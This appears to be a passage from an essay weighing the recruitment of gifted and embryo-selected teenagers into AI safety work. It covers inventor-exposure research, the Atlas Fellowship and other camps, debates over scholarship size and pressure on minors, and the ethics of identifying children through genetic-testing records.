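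The study also found that children from areas with many inventors were more likely to invent, and tended to do so in the same technologies as local inventors. Among adults living in Boston, for example, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, in medical devices. Children who moved to an inventive area while young were also more likely to become inventors. Girls were more likely to take up a technology if women near them patented in it, but not if men did. Bell and colleagues suspect that role models and personal contacts explain these patterns, because good local schools might produce more inventors of every kind but would not explain why girls followed women or why children took up the local speciality.

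This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to influence which field a clever child enters. It also suggests that enhanced children would often become researchers without help from recruiters, because most parents who can afford IVF and embryo screening are well off.

It is less clear that exposure would lead them to safety in particular. A child usually grows up in only one of Silicon Valley and Minneapolis, but safety and capabilities researchers live in the same parts of San Francisco and London, and sometimes work in the same building, so a girl who grew up among them would have role models in both fields. The children in the study also spent years near inventors, whereas a camp lasts ten days. Parents who move to an area with many inventors may differ from other parents in ways that tax records don't show, but that would not easily explain the difference between girls and boys.

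### Objections to recruiting minors

If early exposure works, recruiters have a reason to start with teenagers. Critics of the Atlas Fellowship first objected to how much money it offered high-school students. In the forum post *Atlas Fellowship*, a rejected applicant asked why the students needed $50,000 each and guessed that $5,000 would attract just as many good ones. The applicant had attended SPARC and thought the older camps already did this well for far less.

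Several fellows replied. One might have had to turn down a place at Cambridge because of the cost. Another could afford university but wanted to spend a year working abroad, which their parents would not have paid for. The first fellow also cited a poll in which 36 of 50 to 60 fellows said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their loans. A commenter pointed out that anybody might say so if the answer could lead to a full scholarship. Someone who appears to have been an organiser declined to answer the post because the post had leaked documents and accused a student. The later cut to $10,000 dealt with part of the complaint, but Atlas was also short of a funder by then.

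A large prize can also affect what a teenager says she believes. One fellow defended the scholarship because applicants had to analyse an essay on AI risk, and $50,000 gave them a reason to do it carefully. The money also gave a 15-year-old a reason to work out what the judges wanted to hear. Atlas reduced this danger by asking for a counterargument. But it looked for students who eagerly change their minds when they meet contrary evidence, a good habit that also makes a young person easier to persuade.

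Commenters under the same post worried that funders and recipients were too close socially, and one wanted organisations to publish clear policies on conflicts of interest. Students can also end up in a closed circle. A boy might attend ESPR at 17, join a university group at 19, get advice from 80,000 Hours at 20 and enter MATS at 23. Coefficient Giving has funded all of these. He would have heard about AI risk four times from people who seemed independent of one another, and by then many of his friends would work in the field. If he changed his mind, he could lose friends as well as a job.

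A commenter under Bergal's post reported meeting dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI whatever their background or interests. Another replied that talented people often stay out because they underrate themselves, and that one recruiting organisation had worded its decision emails to point some applicants towards work that might suit them better. 80,000 Hours accepts that recruiters can push people into work that suits them badly, or even does harm. It thinks this is rare because most people just think harder about their careers and notice when advice doesn't fit. That describes a 30-year-old with a job to go back to better than a 16-year-old at a residential camp, who has less experience to compare the advice with and may never have met an adult who took her so seriously.

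The organisers broadened what they taught. SPARC moved away from its original focus on alignment. In its second year, Atlas made the risk from AGI an elective alongside climate change and ending poverty, according to that year's *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, although the Atlas website also advertised a special focus on AI. A camp could go further by telling parents beforehand which careers its funders hope students will choose, inviting a speaker who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and leaving job offers until the students are adults. None of this would cost much, and a student who chose safety work afterwards would have better reason to think the choice was her own.

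### Finding enhanced children

A recruiter who wanted enhanced teenagers in particular would first have to find them. Testing companies and clinics hold the records and have good reason to keep them private. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids most US employers from asking job applicants for genetic information, which would probably include an embryo's test results. The Act doesn't cover a charity that runs a summer camp.

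A company's buyer can still acquire its genetic records, as happened with 23andMe's customer data after the ancestry-testing company went bankrupt in 2025. A rich philanthropist could try to buy an embryo-testing company for its records. The purchase might not help much, because the files would contain the parents' names and their embryos' scores but might not show which embryo became a child, or whether any did.

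A recruiter with a complete list would face a worse problem because some of the children would not know they were on it. A 16-year-old might learn from a camp invitation that her parents had chosen her embryo for its intelligence score, and that a stranger wanted to recruit her because of it. Even an invitation that didn't mention embryos could reveal this if only children from selected embryos received one. Atlas once offered $500 to people who nominated students, according to comments on *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, but nobody should make that offer to fertility clinic staff.

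Parents who chose an embryo because they feared AI, like the clients Stephen Hsu described, would probably look for a camp such as ESPR without prompting. But their children are the most likely to have grown up hearing about their mission, so an organiser would have particular reason to make sure that the children themselves wanted to come.

Recruiters can avoid these problems by inviting every able student and testing ability directly. Atlas's application opened with a logic puzzle in which Aisha is analysing Brett's genes, Brett is analysing Carmen's, and Carmen is analysing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius don't, and nobody knows whether Carmen does. Is anyone who has the gene analysing someone who lacks it? (Yes. If Carmen has it, she is analysing Darius, who doesn't. If she lacks it, Brett, who has it, is analysing her.) A correct answer gives the recruiter useful evidence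 of a student's ability without anyone examining the student's genes.

Open recruitment would also find many more people, since on the previous section's figures 96 per cent of those with IQs above 145 would not be enhanced. Open camps can start with students who are already 16, whereas a child born in 2026 can't attend ESPR until 2042. If advanced AI may come soon, this weakens the case for working with embryos much more than the case for working with high-school students, though a reply under Bergal's post, apparently her own, accepts that it weakens the high-school case too.

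The camps may also have closed by 2042. Atlas lasted less than two years. SPARC has run for 14 years, and its organisers say that if it ends, it will most likely be because the instructors have moved on to other projects. Parents who choose an embryo this year hoping that MATS will one day recruit their child are relying on a programme that is only about five years old.
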